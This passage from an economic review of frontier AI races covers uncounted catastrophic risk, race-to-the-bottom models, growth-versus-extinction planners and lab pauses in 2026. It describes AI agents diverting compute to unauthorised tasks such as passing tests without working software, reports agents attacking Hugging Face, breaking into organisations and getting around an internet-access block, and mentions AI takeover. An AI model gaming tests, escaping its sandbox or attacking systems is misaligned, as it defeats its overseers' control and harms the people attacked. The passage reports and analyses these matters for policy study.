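Safety research doesn't involve the same conflict between benefits and harms, at least when it only makes existing systems safer. Suppose a lab can discover a method that lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage point once all three labs use it. The method saves each lab an expected 1 and the public an expected 5, for a total of 8. The lab that pays for the discovery counts only its own 1, an eighth of the total.

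If the discovery costs 4, it is worth twice that, but no lab will pay for it alone, and the three labs together would pay at most 3. Their agreement could therefore reduce the harm they do to each other and still fail to produce safety research that is clearly worth having.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies pay large upfront costs for safety research before they know whether a method works. Because rivals can also use a company's findings, the paper predicts that companies will do too little exploratory safety research.

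Companies have more reason to pay for safety work that also improves their products. Customers will pay more for a coding model that follows instructions, so a lab may make its models reliable even if it doesn't care about catastrophe. If a finding in the example also earned its discoverer 5 from customers, the lab would count a benefit of 6 and pay the cost of 4. The shortage of safety work should therefore be worst where customers don't notice the results, such as in studying failures that only much stronger models could produce.

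Keeping a safety method secret doesn't solve the problem. A lab may profit from having safer products than its rivals, but its rivals' systems stay as dangerous as before. If the three labs contribute equally to the risk, a method that only one of them uses removes a third of the risk it would remove if all three used it. In the example, the method's value falls from 8 to about 2.7.

### Losses that a company cannot pay

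In principle, courts could make companies count other people's losses by ordering them to pay for the harm they cause, but bankruptcy limits how much they can pay. Suppose the 1,000 a lab loses in a catastrophe is everything it owns. An order to pay the public another 5,000 wouldn't change the lab's decision, because it would have nothing left to pay with. It would still count an expected loss of 1 per unit of effort and choose 9 units.

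Legal scholars call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay for all the damage it might cause. Such a company will ignore any liability above what it owns. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies this idea, which it takes from the economist Steven Shavell, to companies that sell legal advice from AI. The paper finds the problem acute because many of these companies are young and have little money, and it notes that many also limit their liability in their terms of service. The largest AI companies could pay for far greater harms than a legal start-up, so the problem matters less for their everyday mistakes. But no company could pay for a catastrophe that affects most of humanity, and after an irreversible loss of human control there might be no working court to order payment.

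Limited liability can make a lab's owners count even less than the lab's full loss of 1,000, because shareholders can lose only the money they put in. If the owners supplied 400 of the 1,000 and lenders supplied the rest on fixed terms, the owners would count an expected loss of only 0.4 per unit and choose 9.6 units. With three such labs, the chance of a catastrophe would be 2.88 percent. Lenders who watched the lab closely could demand more interest as it sped up, which would make the owners count more of the loss.

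Even a company that can pay may escape liability because nobody can prove that it caused the harm. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, appear late or are difficult to trace. Their example is AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The harm to the victims isn't part of what the company spends to develop the product.

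### Developers would die too

A natural objection is that developers already have the strongest possible reason to be careful because, unlike a factory's pollution, an AI catastrophe might kill everyone, including the people who run AI companies.

The reply is right that developers count some of the risk. In the example, each lab's loss of 1,000 can include the value its leaders place on their own lives, and that loss is why they choose 9 and not 10. But a person can run the same risk as everyone else and still make a different trade-off. If a bus driver who gets a bonus for arriving early speeds on a mountain road, he risks his own life along with his passengers', but he alone gets the bonus. He may therefore drive faster than they would like without being suicidal.

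Holding back also gives a lab only limited protection, because its rivals can still cause the catastrophe. Suppose two labs choose 9 and the third considers dropping from 9 to 5. The chance of a catastrophe would fall from 2.7 to 2.3 percent, cutting the third lab's expected loss by 4. But the lab would give up 12 in gains from its research, so it stays at 9. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) studies a race in which a catastrophe hits all competitors alike, and similarly concludes that raising the risk does not stop them from racing.

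In the takeoff scenario of Gan's model, a catastrophe at any of three labs destroys everything that all three have at stake. Each month of delay reduces the value of a lab's stake by 0.25 percent, because money is worth less the later it arrives. Suppose that delaying all three labs by a month would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.005. Each lab would accept a common rule requiring this delay, because it would gain twice as much in safety as it lost by waiting. A lab that delayed alone would achieve only a third of that reduction, about 0.0017, so it would not delay on its own. The fear of losing everything would lead a lab to delay alone only if the same month at all three labs would lower the hazard by at least 0.0075.

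If nothing else pushed the labs to hurry, concern for their own stakes would lead them to take 55 months over the scenario's run, with a 12 percent probability of catastrophe. That is far slower than the 18-month run, with its 75 percent probability, but the risk is still about twice the 6 percent they would choose together under the common rule, which would stretch the run to 69 months. The reply therefore explains why developers might be cautious if they cared only about what they stood to lose, but not why they would hurry. In Gan's model, much of the hurry comes from the contest for first place.

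Fear of a catastrophe might even make people less careful. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that someone who expects humanity to die out has a reason to enjoy things now, and so is less willing to give something up today for a safer future. Expecting only one's own death has a weaker effect on people who care about children who will outlive them. This argument about impatience is theoretical, and it should apply less to people who can noticeably lower the risk themselves.

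Concern for others would change a lab's choice more than fear of death would. If a lab's leaders cared as much about everyone else's gains and losses as about their own, they would choose 5 in the example, even if the other labs stayed at 9. Their lab's expected net gain would then be 14.5 instead of 22.5. Some developers may be willing to accept the smaller gain, but investors who don't share their concern have reason to object.

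### When companies install too much AI capacity

The three-lab example treats the risk per unit of effort as given. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, derives the risk from what AI agents do with the computing capacity that companies give them. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, but the paper gives his own views. His model covers how much capacity ordinary companies install and use, so it bears on capability research only indirectly. It is still useful because it lets wages and prices adjust throughout the economy, which could in principle correct the companies' mistakes.

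In the model, a company's owner hands computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent uses part of it for work the owner wants, such as writing software, and diverts the rest to an unauthorised task, such as passing tests without making the software work. Its objective includes both the company's expected profit and a score from the unauthorised task. The owner knows this but cannot control how the agent uses the capacity. After the agent divides the capacity, the owner hires workers and production begins. A disaster may then destroy part of everyone's output, and this is more likely the more capacity agents divert across the whole economy.

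Prices limit diversion, an effect Pinter calls price discipline. When agents divert more capacity, workers have less useful AI to work with, so companies want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable. Because the agents' objective includes profit, this gives them a reason to put capacity back into useful work.

The shared risk weakens that discipline. More diversion makes a disaster more likely, which lowers the profit companies can expect to keep. Pinter assumes that a disaster doesn't reduce the score from the unauthorised task, so diversion becomes more attractive compared with useful work. If this feedback is strong, the same economy can settle at quite different levels of diversion. In one example, where a disaster destroys 99 percent of output, agents could divert about 3, 35 or 87 percent of capacity.

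Pinter then lets owners choose how much capacity to install. Each owner compares the cost with the extra profit, but takes wages and the probability of a disaster as given, since one small company can hardly change either. When all companies expand together, they change both. The return to society then falls short of the owners' return for three reasons:

- **Price effect.** Companies compete for the same workers and push up wages. Useful AI becomes less profitable, so agents divert more of the new capacity than any owner expected.
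- **Incentive effect.** The extra diversion makes a disaster more likely, which lowers expected profits and gives agents a further reason to divert capacity.
- **Direct risk effect.** People face a higher chance of losing part of what the economy produces.

A higher wage normally only moves money from owners to workers, which an economist would not count as a loss to society. Here the price effect also changes what the agents do, and nobody pays for that change.

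Because all three effects work in the same direction, a small coordinated cut in capacity makes people better off on average. In Pinter's illustration, owners install 1 unit of capacity, at which point the marginal cost is 0.200 and the marginal benefit to society is 0.141. The best level is about 0.86 units. The result holds only if agents divert some capacity and each extra unit diverted leads, through the shared risk, to less than one further unit being diverted. In the illustration with three possible outcomes, the second condition fails at the middle outcome, where a small increase in capacity would help instead.

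If owners hire workers before the agents divide up the capacity, the price effect disappears, but the other two effects still make a small cut worthwhile. If owners could prevent diversion completely, all three effects would disappear and the market would install the right amount of capacity.

To gauge the size of these effects, Pinter asked four AI models for plausible values and collected twelve sets of answers. In the central scenarios, agents divert 1 to 7 percent of capacity and the probability of a disaster is 0.1 to 1.3 percent. The shared-risk feedback raises diversion by at most 0.13 percentage points. The AI models also gave more extreme scenarios, two of which have disaster probabilities of about 68 and 83 percent. None of the answers comes from observed behaviour, so the low central figures are weak evidence that the problem is small.

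### When one industry should have more

Pinter's result can reverse when the economy has more than one industry. He considers two industries, software and consumer devices, that both supply parts of a final product. If device makers install more AI capacity, they produce more devices and software becomes relatively scarce. Its price rises, which makes useful work more profitable for software companies. Their agents then divert less of the existing capacity.

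In his numerical example, agents divert 61 percent of software capacity but only 0.25 percent of device capacity. An extra unit of software capacity raises total diversion by 0.634 units, while an extra unit of device capacity lowers it by 0.021. Device makers don't count the useful work they encourage in the other industry, so they install too little capacity, while software companies install too much.

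A charge on AI capacity can therefore help or harm, depending on who pays it. For this example, the table shows the effects of introducing a small charge and returning the money to households, as rates of change per unit of charge.

| Who pays the charge | Software capacity | Device capacity | Total diversion | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software companies | −0.440 | +0.019 | −0.279 | +0.029 |
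| Device makers | +0.021 | −0.484 | +0.024 | −0.007 |
| Both | −0.419 | −0.465 | −0.256 | +0.022 |

The common charge works even though it has the drawback of discouraging investment in devices, because the gain from having less software capacity is larger. The charge raised welfare in all 27 combinations of reward settings that Pinter tried. A small expansion in devices raised welfare in 25 of them, but lowered total diversion in only 14 of those 25. In the other 11, the gain in useful production outweighed the extra risk.

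The exception for devices depends on software and devices being complements. If buyers can easily replace software with devices, expanding one industry no longer raises the value of the other's work enough to reduce total diversion, and a small cut in capacity helps again wherever agents divert some of it. A government would need to know a great deal about both industries to set separate charges. Pinter writes that his numbers only illustrate what a charge can do.

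He also considers safety spending, by letting companies pay for checks, such as hidden software tests, that make it harder for agents to gain from unauthorised tasks. More checking at the same capacity reduces diversion, but companies don't necessarily buy too little of it. When they all check more, useful production expands and wages rise, which cancels part of the benefit each owner expected. Without the shared risk, companies would buy slightly too much checking, but with it they could buy either too much or too little.

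Moving a little money from AI capacity to checking has a clearer effect. When the shift starts from the companies' own choices, better control makes up for the lost capacity, so useful output barely changes at first while diversion falls. The lower risk of disaster then encourages more useful work. Under the same condition on the feedback as before, this shift makes people better off on average, even in cases where adding checks without cutting capacity would not.

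## How competition to be first adds to the speed

So far in the three-lab example, each lab's gain from its research has not depended on what its rivals did. In practice, the company that first reaches a new level of AI may win customers, investors and staff that its rivals then can't get. Labs already move faster because they leave some of the risk out of their decisions, and the chance to be first gives them a separate reason to hurry.

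Suppose the labs in the example also compete for a prize of 45, and each lab's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If all three choose 9 units, as before, each can gain by doing a little more. They settle at 10 units each, where a further unit adds 1 to a lab's expected prize, 1 to its expected loss and nothing to its other gains. Each lab's chance of winning is still one in three, but the chance of a catastrophe has risen from 2.7 to 3.0 percent and each lab's expected net gain is 2.5 lower. If the labs chose together, they would still choose 7 units each, because one of them gets the prize at any speed.

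### Skimping on safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of this problem, in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

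A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, or how much they mind a rival winning. A second number, *µ*, measures how much skill affects who wins, compared with skimping on safety. When *µ* is low, a team can get far ahead by skimping.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But one time in *n* the team would have won anyway, and then the cut only raises its chance of a disaster by *d*. These two effects balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the probability of a disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. If the teams don't mind losing, *e* is 0 and they take every precaution, so all the danger in this case comes from wanting to win.

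The table applies the paper's formulas to teams with an enmity of 1, for whom a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

| What each team knows | Disaster (%), *µ* = 2, two teams | *µ* = 2, five teams | *µ* = 10, two teams | *µ* = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Only its own | 33 | 67 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Everyone's | 42 | 67 | 10 | 22 |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams than when there are fewer.

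The race is more dangerous when teams know about their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety to catch up. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it cuts safety precautions whenever the runner-up is close behind. The teams are always safest when they know no one's capability, including their own, although at low enmity and low *µ* it can be safer for them to know everyone's capability than only their own.

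Each team chooses its level of safety once and can't respond to the others afterwards. The result is therefore about the effect of knowing who is ahead, and it doesn't show whether companies would slow down if they could see each other slowing down.

### More companies, and rivals who would race anyway

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies how firms divide limited resources between speed and safety when they race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. The paper finds that when more firms share the same pool of resources, the firms put more of it into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

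Gan finds a similar effect in the takeoff scenario, though there each new lab brings its own compute. Two racing labs would put 11 percent of their compute into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 53 percent. Three labs would put in 50 percent, raising the probability to 75 percent, and four would put in 95 percent, raising it to 81 percent. In these figures, the total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs, so the extra risk comes only from the labs' incentives. If each new lab also adds its own hazard, each lab may do less research, but in the cases Gan tried, from one lab to five, the total risk still rises with every lab added.

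Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that once the number of firms passes a certain threshold, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it races, so it may as well try to win. For example, suppose a race among other firms gives everyone a 30 percent chance of losing 100. A firm that stays out expects to lose 30. If joining raises the chance to 33 percent but brings an expected prize of 10, the firm expects to lose only 23 by joining. It will join, although it would prefer that nobody raced.

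Competition to be first could explain why some AI leaders warn about AI while investing billions in it. According to UChicago Harris, it could also explain why they ask for regulation, since rules that bind every firm would reduce the pressure to give up safety. A firm may also benefit from credibly committing to a slower pace, because its rivals should then slow down too, which may leave everyone better off. In Gan's model, however, rivals may speed up instead if the prize is small compared with what the labs will own whoever wins.

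David Tan, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that making the catastrophe worse won't stop such a race. In a simplified version of his argument, either of two players can deploy AGI first. The player that does so spends 10 and wins 100 if there is no catastrophe, but there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each player loses 1,000. The player that deploys first expects 80 − 10 − 200, or −130. The player that waits while its rival deploys expects −200, so going first is better by 70. If each player would lose 10,000 instead, both values fall by 1,800, to −1,930 and −2,000, and going first is still better by 70.

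The harm from the catastrophe cancels out of each player's decision because both suffer it whoever deploys. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy despite expecting a loss, and shows that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. He also predicts that smaller disasters, or "warning shots", would not slow the race, because the prize for winning would be just as large.

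The argument depends on the rival deploying anyway and causing the same danger. Suppose instead that waiting lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 20 to 19 percent, perhaps because the rival then has time for another month of testing. If the catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000, waiting reduces a player's expected loss by only 10, which is less than the advantage of 70 from going first. If it would mean a loss of 10,000, waiting reduces the expected loss by 100, and the player should wait. So the size of the catastrophe affects the decision if waiting makes the catastrophe even slightly less likely.

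Tan discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which restraint is stable if the expected harm from AGI going wrong is greater than the advantage of being first. He attributes the difference between their result and his to timing, since their players are deciding whether to start a race, while his are already in one.

### When rivals can hold back without an agreement

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, use this exchange to motivate a model of two firms that decide when to permanently stop developing a dangerous technology. In the model, only further development is dangerous, so firms that stop keep their profits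 safely.

In this model, a firm wants to continue as long as the percentage increase in its profits from the next step is greater than the probability that the step causes a disaster. Some of that increase comes from having a better product, and some from taking customers from its rival.

In one of the paper's numerical illustrations, a unit of progress raises a firm's profits at a rate of 30 percent through better products and, when the firms are level, at a further 50 percent by taking customers from the rival. The hazard of disaster starts at 20 percent per unit and grows. If the firms always moved together, neither could take the other's customers, and they would do best to stop when the hazard reached 30 percent. That would happen after 1.0 unit of progress, with a 22 percent probability of disaster along the way. Competition can lead them to continue until the hazard reaches 80 percent,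 after 3.5 units, with a 78 percent probability of disaster. If they are still level then, neither has gained any customers from the other.

If each firm sees at once when its rival stops, competition can't carry them beyond that point, because a firm can stop there knowing that its rival will see this and stop too. But if firms find out slowly enough, both may race forever and disaster becomes certain. The same happens if each firm thinks its rival is likely to be reckless and never stop. Faster detection doesn't always help, because each firm also loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops.

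Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model firms that can slow down, pause and restart. Safety advances at a fixed speed below the firms' top speed, and the hazard of catastrophe depends on how far the leading firm's capability exceeds safety. Firms that pace themselves advance only as fast as safety does.

In one of the paper's examples, safety advances at half the firms' top speed. A unit of a firm's own progress makes its profits grow by a rate of 2, and a unit of its rival's progress makes them shrink by a rate of 1. If both firms race instead of pacing, each gains an extra half unit per period, so profits grow faster by 0.5. But a firm that paces while its rival races gives up 1 in growth, because the rival advances anyway. This creates three ranges for the hazard that firms face when they race:

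- **Below 0.5.** Both firms gain more from racing than they lose from the danger, so lasting restraint is impossible.
- **Between 0.5 and 1.** Both firms prefer that everyone paces, but each will race if it expects the other to. Either outcome can sustain itself.
- **Above 1.** The danger is high enough that a firm would slow down even against a rival that races, so endless racing can't sustain itself and pacing can.

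The middle range exists only because a rival's progress reduces a firm's profits. In this range, a firm that slows down against a rival that will race regardless may lose very little. In the paper's example, with a hazard equivalent to 0.9, the firm that slows down gets about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced.

Fudenberg and Koh's model and Tan's differ on whether danger restrains firms. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the leading firm can lower the shared hazard by pausing, and its rival also has a reason to keep the hazard low. In Tan's, players can't lower the hazard by waiting. Real labs are probably somewhere in between, since a lab that pauses removes the danger from its own work but not from its rivals' work.

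Secrecy makes pacing harder. If firms learn about each other's models only at release, a firm can race in private and build a lead before anyone responds. In the same example, with a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40 times each firm's starting profit, and open racing is worth 0.345 times. Racing in secret indefinitely while the rival paces would be worth 0.417 times, so a firm would be tempted to cheat. Firms keep pacing in this example only if a firm's progress becomes visible within about 0.6 of a period.

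Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a benefit in outside evaluators who track a company's unreleased work, as in the first step of Amodei's plan. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, because the two models involve different uses of knowledge. A team that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, but a company that can see its rival keeping to a slower pace has less reason to fear falling behind. It also knows that its rival would notice if it sped up.

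### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

Gan's model of competing labs tries to measure how much the prize and the uncounted risk each contribute to the speed. The three labs in the takeoff scenario compete for commercial leadership, and this prize makes up half of their total value at the end of the run. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win it. Gan assumes that racing labs put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, then works out how much an early arrival must raise a lab's chance of winning for this to be its best choice. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals would have to win 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were level.

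Without a contest to be first, a lab that decides alone accepts a month's delay only if the same delay at all three labs would lower the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0075. The contest raises this threshold by 0.075, to about 0.083, or 33 times the common rule's threshold of 0.0025.

The table shows what labs would do with and without each of these two pressures. The 37-month figure comes from Gan's formula for how long the run takes at a given research share.

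| What speeds the labs up | Share of compute for capability research (%) | Length of the run (months) | Probability of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contest and the uncounted risk | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| The contest only | 3.1 | 37 | 33 |
| The uncounted risk only | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |

The common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75 to 6 percent. If Gan removes the contest first, the probability falls to 12 percent, so the contest seems to account for 91 percent of the reduction. If he first makes each lab count all the hazard that its own research adds, the probability falls to 33 percent. Removing the contest then lowers it to 6 percent, which is 39 percent of the reduction. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent.

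The two pressures multiply each other. When a lab counts only a third of the hazard, every benefit of speed, including better odds of winning the prize, weighs three times as much in its decision. The order in which the pressures are removed therefore matters, because whichever is removed first seems to account for nearly all of the extra speed.

Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, which the common rule lowers to about 4 percent. The contest accounts for 69 percent of the difference if he removes it first and 20 percent if he removes it second, an average of 44 percent. On average, the uncounted risk therefore accounts for more of the difference than the contest does in this lower-risk case.

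These percentages depend heavily on the assumption that racing labs use half their compute for capability research. Gan infers the value of an early arrival from this assumed share, so the contest accounts for any hurry that the other pressures don't explain. When catastrophe is less likely, delay adds less safety, so a weaker contest is enough to explain the same share.

In some cases, no contest of any strength makes 50 percent the labs' best choice:

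- **Low risk.** If the probability at full speed is below about 12 percent, labs would put more than half their compute into capability research even without a contest, simply because they count a third of the hazard and want their money sooner. The surveys of AI researchers mentioned earlier have medians in this range, though Gan argues that a probability for a full-speed run should be higher than a general forecast.
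- **A short run.** If a full-speed run takes less than about 13 months, each month at a given capability is so dangerous that labs save a lot of state hazard by hurrying. In a 9-month run, a lab whose rivals use 50 percent would do better either by slowing almost to a halt or by racing as fast as it can.

The contest still matters in short runs. If Gan keeps the contest as strong as in the 18-month case, labs in a 9-month or 12-month run put 95 percent of their compute into capability research, the most the model allows. Removing the contest first still closes more than 90 percent of the difference in risk.

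Because the common rule serves only the labs, the best timeline for society could be shorter or longer than 69 months. Customers, for instance, would wait 51 months longer for the most capable AI systems. The model also keeps each lab's research share constant throughout, so a lab can't hold back only when the danger is greatest.

Competition can cancel part of the benefit of better safety research. If safety researchers in the scenario learned 25 percent faster and labs kept their original speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But racing labs would raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the probability would fall only to 66 percent. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth when they keep level with safety. How real companies respond may depend on whether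 they treat better safety as permission to go faster or as a limit they must not exceed.

### Companies that paused alone in 2026

*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of frontier AI, argues that each company can slow itself but not the others. A company that paused alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. To show how much money is behind the companies, the paper cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

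But OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work that summer. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

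OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in training got around a block on internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that the pause also covered other training and testing in which OpenAI's most capable models use tools. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

These pauses disprove the claim that no lab ever slows down alone. They are also some evidence against Tan's prediction about warning shots, though OpenAI began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run. The pauses are consistent with the weaker claim that competition makes labs slow down less than they would if they acted together.

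A short pause barely reduces a lab's chance of winning a race. In Gan's contest, a lab's chance of beating two evenly matched rivals drops from 33.3 to about 32.6 percent if it falls two weeks behind them, and to 17 percent if it falls a year behind. A company that would accept a two-week delay therefore might not accept a year-long one.

An incident can also change what a lab believes about its own risk. Suppose the labs in the three-lab example, without the prize, learn that each unit of effort is three times as dangerous as they thought. Each lab's own expected loss per unit would rise from 1 to 3, so it would cut its effort from 9 to 7 units without any agreement. But the expected loss to everyone would rise from 8 to 24 per unit, and the planner would cut effort from 5 units to zero, so the labs would still be going much too fast.

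Each company had its own incidents to deal with, which explains the overlapping summer pauses more simply than Fudenberg and Koh's pacing, in which each company holds back because the other does. OpenAI's September pause had no fixed end date, so it could become a harder test if rivals released stronger models while it continued.

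## How much growth and delay a planner would trade for safety

The common rule in Gan's model gives the best pace for the three labs, not for everyone. To work out how fast a planner would go, economists usually start by assuming that everyone is the same average person and shares equally in every gain and loss. This hides who wins and who loses, but it makes it easier to see the basic trade-off between faster growth, which makes people richer, and the risk of extinction, which would take away everything they have.

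### How long to run a dangerous technology

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models a planner who chooses how many years, *T*, to run an AI. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows by 10 percent a year, but each year also carries a fixed chance that everyone dies. For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and survivors then enjoy the higher consumption forever.

Let *g* be the growth rate, *δ* the annual chance of extinction, and *u(c)* the well-being that a person gets from consumption *c*, with death counting as zero. Humanity survives with probability *e*^(−*δT*), and consumption rises from *c*₀ to *c*₀*e*^(*gT*). The planner therefore chooses *T* to maximise

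*e*^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*₀*e*^(*gT*))

Running the AI slightly longer raises well-being at a rate of *g* × *c* × *u′(c)*, where *u′(c)* is the value of one extra unit of consumption. It also creates a risk of losing *u(c)*, at a rate of *δ*. The planner should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

*u(c)* / (*c* × *u′(c)*) = *g*/*δ*

Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about 6 years of consumption to Americans today, because standard estimates value a year of life at about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. The planner runs the AI only while this number is below the growth rate divided by the annual risk. If the AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk, the planner runs it until people are so rich that a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption to them. If the annual risk is 2 percent, the limit is only 5 years, so the planner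 never switches the AI on. The highest annual risk worth taking is a sixth of the growth rate, or about 1.7 percent.

How long the planner runs the AI depends on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. A person who becomes ten times richer values an extra dollar a tenth as much as before if their risk aversion is 1 (logarithmic utility), and a hundredth as much if it is 2. The table gives Jones's results for an annual risk of 1 percent, a figure he describes as "completely made up".

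| Risk aversion | Years of running the AI | Consumption afterwards (today = 1) | Chance of extinction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2 |

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If risk aversion is 2 instead, well-being in Jones's calibration is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. Well-being is then 6 today and can never reach 7, so even unlimited wealth would raise it by only a sixth. A planner with these preferences would soon stop risking everyone's life for more growth.

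Running the AI is attractive here because the model assumes that the economy stops growing whenever the AI is off. Tom Houlden removed this assumption in an online post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI, the best length of time for a planner with almost logarithmic utility to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. At a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, the shorter run lowers the total chance of extinction from 31 to 14 percent.

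### What longer lives change

AI that speeds up science might also cure diseases. Jones includes this possibility in a second model, in which the planner decides once whether to adopt AI and all the extinction risk arrives immediately. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. The table shows the highest risk the planner would accept for different benefits.

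| Risk aversion | 10 percent growth (%) | 10 percent growth and half the death rate (%) | Infinite consumption (%) | Infinite consumption and half the death rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 | 57 | 93 | 95 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 29 | 7.1 | 30 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 27 | 2.6 | 27 |

For a planner with a risk aversion of 2, halving the death rate matters far more than making everyone infinitely rich. In the model, if well-being today is 6 a year, the whole future is worth 325 without AI, 342 with faster growth, and 458 with both faster growth and longer lives. Adopting AI is worthwhile if the chance of survival multiplied by the new value is more than 325. The planner would accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent for growth alone and up to 29 percent for growth with longer lives.

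Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Houlden gives the example of someone who values each future year 1 percent less than the one before and has a 1 percent chance of dying each year. This person's expected future years are worth 50 years today, and halving the death rate raises that to about 67. They would therefore be equally well off accepting or refusing a one-in-four chance of dying immediately in exchange for the lower death rate, even without any gain in consumption.

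The prospect of longer lives makes a planner more willing to take a risk, but only if the alternative is never having the technology. Jones notes that if investment in safety can lower the risk, it may be best to delay AI until the risk stops falling.

### The price of a year's delay

Jones's second model also gives the reduction in extinction risk that would justify a delay. Take a planner with a risk aversion of 2 who expects AI to bring 10 percent growth and halve the death rate, at a 10 percent risk of extinction. That risk is well below the 29 percent limit, so adopting AI now is better than never adopting it. But waiting a year is better still if it lowers the risk by more than about half a percentage point, to below about 9.5 percent.

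That is a small sacrifice if safety research works well. This planner would wait about 33 months, until the risk had fallen to about 0.6 percent, if waiting itself carried no danger and the learning rate were the one fitted in Gan's takeoff scenario, about 8 percent a month. The estimate ignores anything people might find out about the size of the risk while they wait.

Houlden studied pauses in a version of Jones's first model in which AI brings 30 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk. He assumed a six-month pause would lower the annual risk to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause was worthwhile only when risk aversion was low and either the planner discounted the future little or the pause cut the risk to 0.9 percent. At best, the pause raised the value of the future by 3.27 percent, while in the worst cases it lowered that value by around 0.4 percent.

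Houlden then let the planner choose the length of the pause. His original results suggested that the planner would pause only if the risk fell quickly and the planner had either low risk aversion or a low discount rate (the rate at which the planner marks down future benefits). On 14 August 2025, he added a correction to *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*. His code had identified pauses that were better than slightly shorter or longer ones, but not always the best pause overall. The original table is unreliable because, under the new code, some pause is best in cases where the first version had gone wrong.

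Solving his problem again for one case gives a best pause of nearly 15 years, much longer than the six months he first considered. This case assumes that risk aversion is 2, the discount rate is 2 percent, and each year of pause lowers the annual risk by about 10 percent. After the pause, the planner runs the AI for about six years with a total risk of 1.4 percent, instead of running it immediately for two and a half years with a total risk of 2.4 percent. The pause is long because safety improves slowly in this case and extra wealth adds little to well-being, so delaying that wealth does little harm.

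### A planner who usually refuses

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk a planner would accept from transformative AI, AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They argue that explosive growth would require AI to take over important decisions too, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. The planner can keep humans in charge, with consumption growing by 1.75 percent a year, or accept an AI takeover, which would bring much faster growth but also a chance that the AI's goals conflict with human survival.

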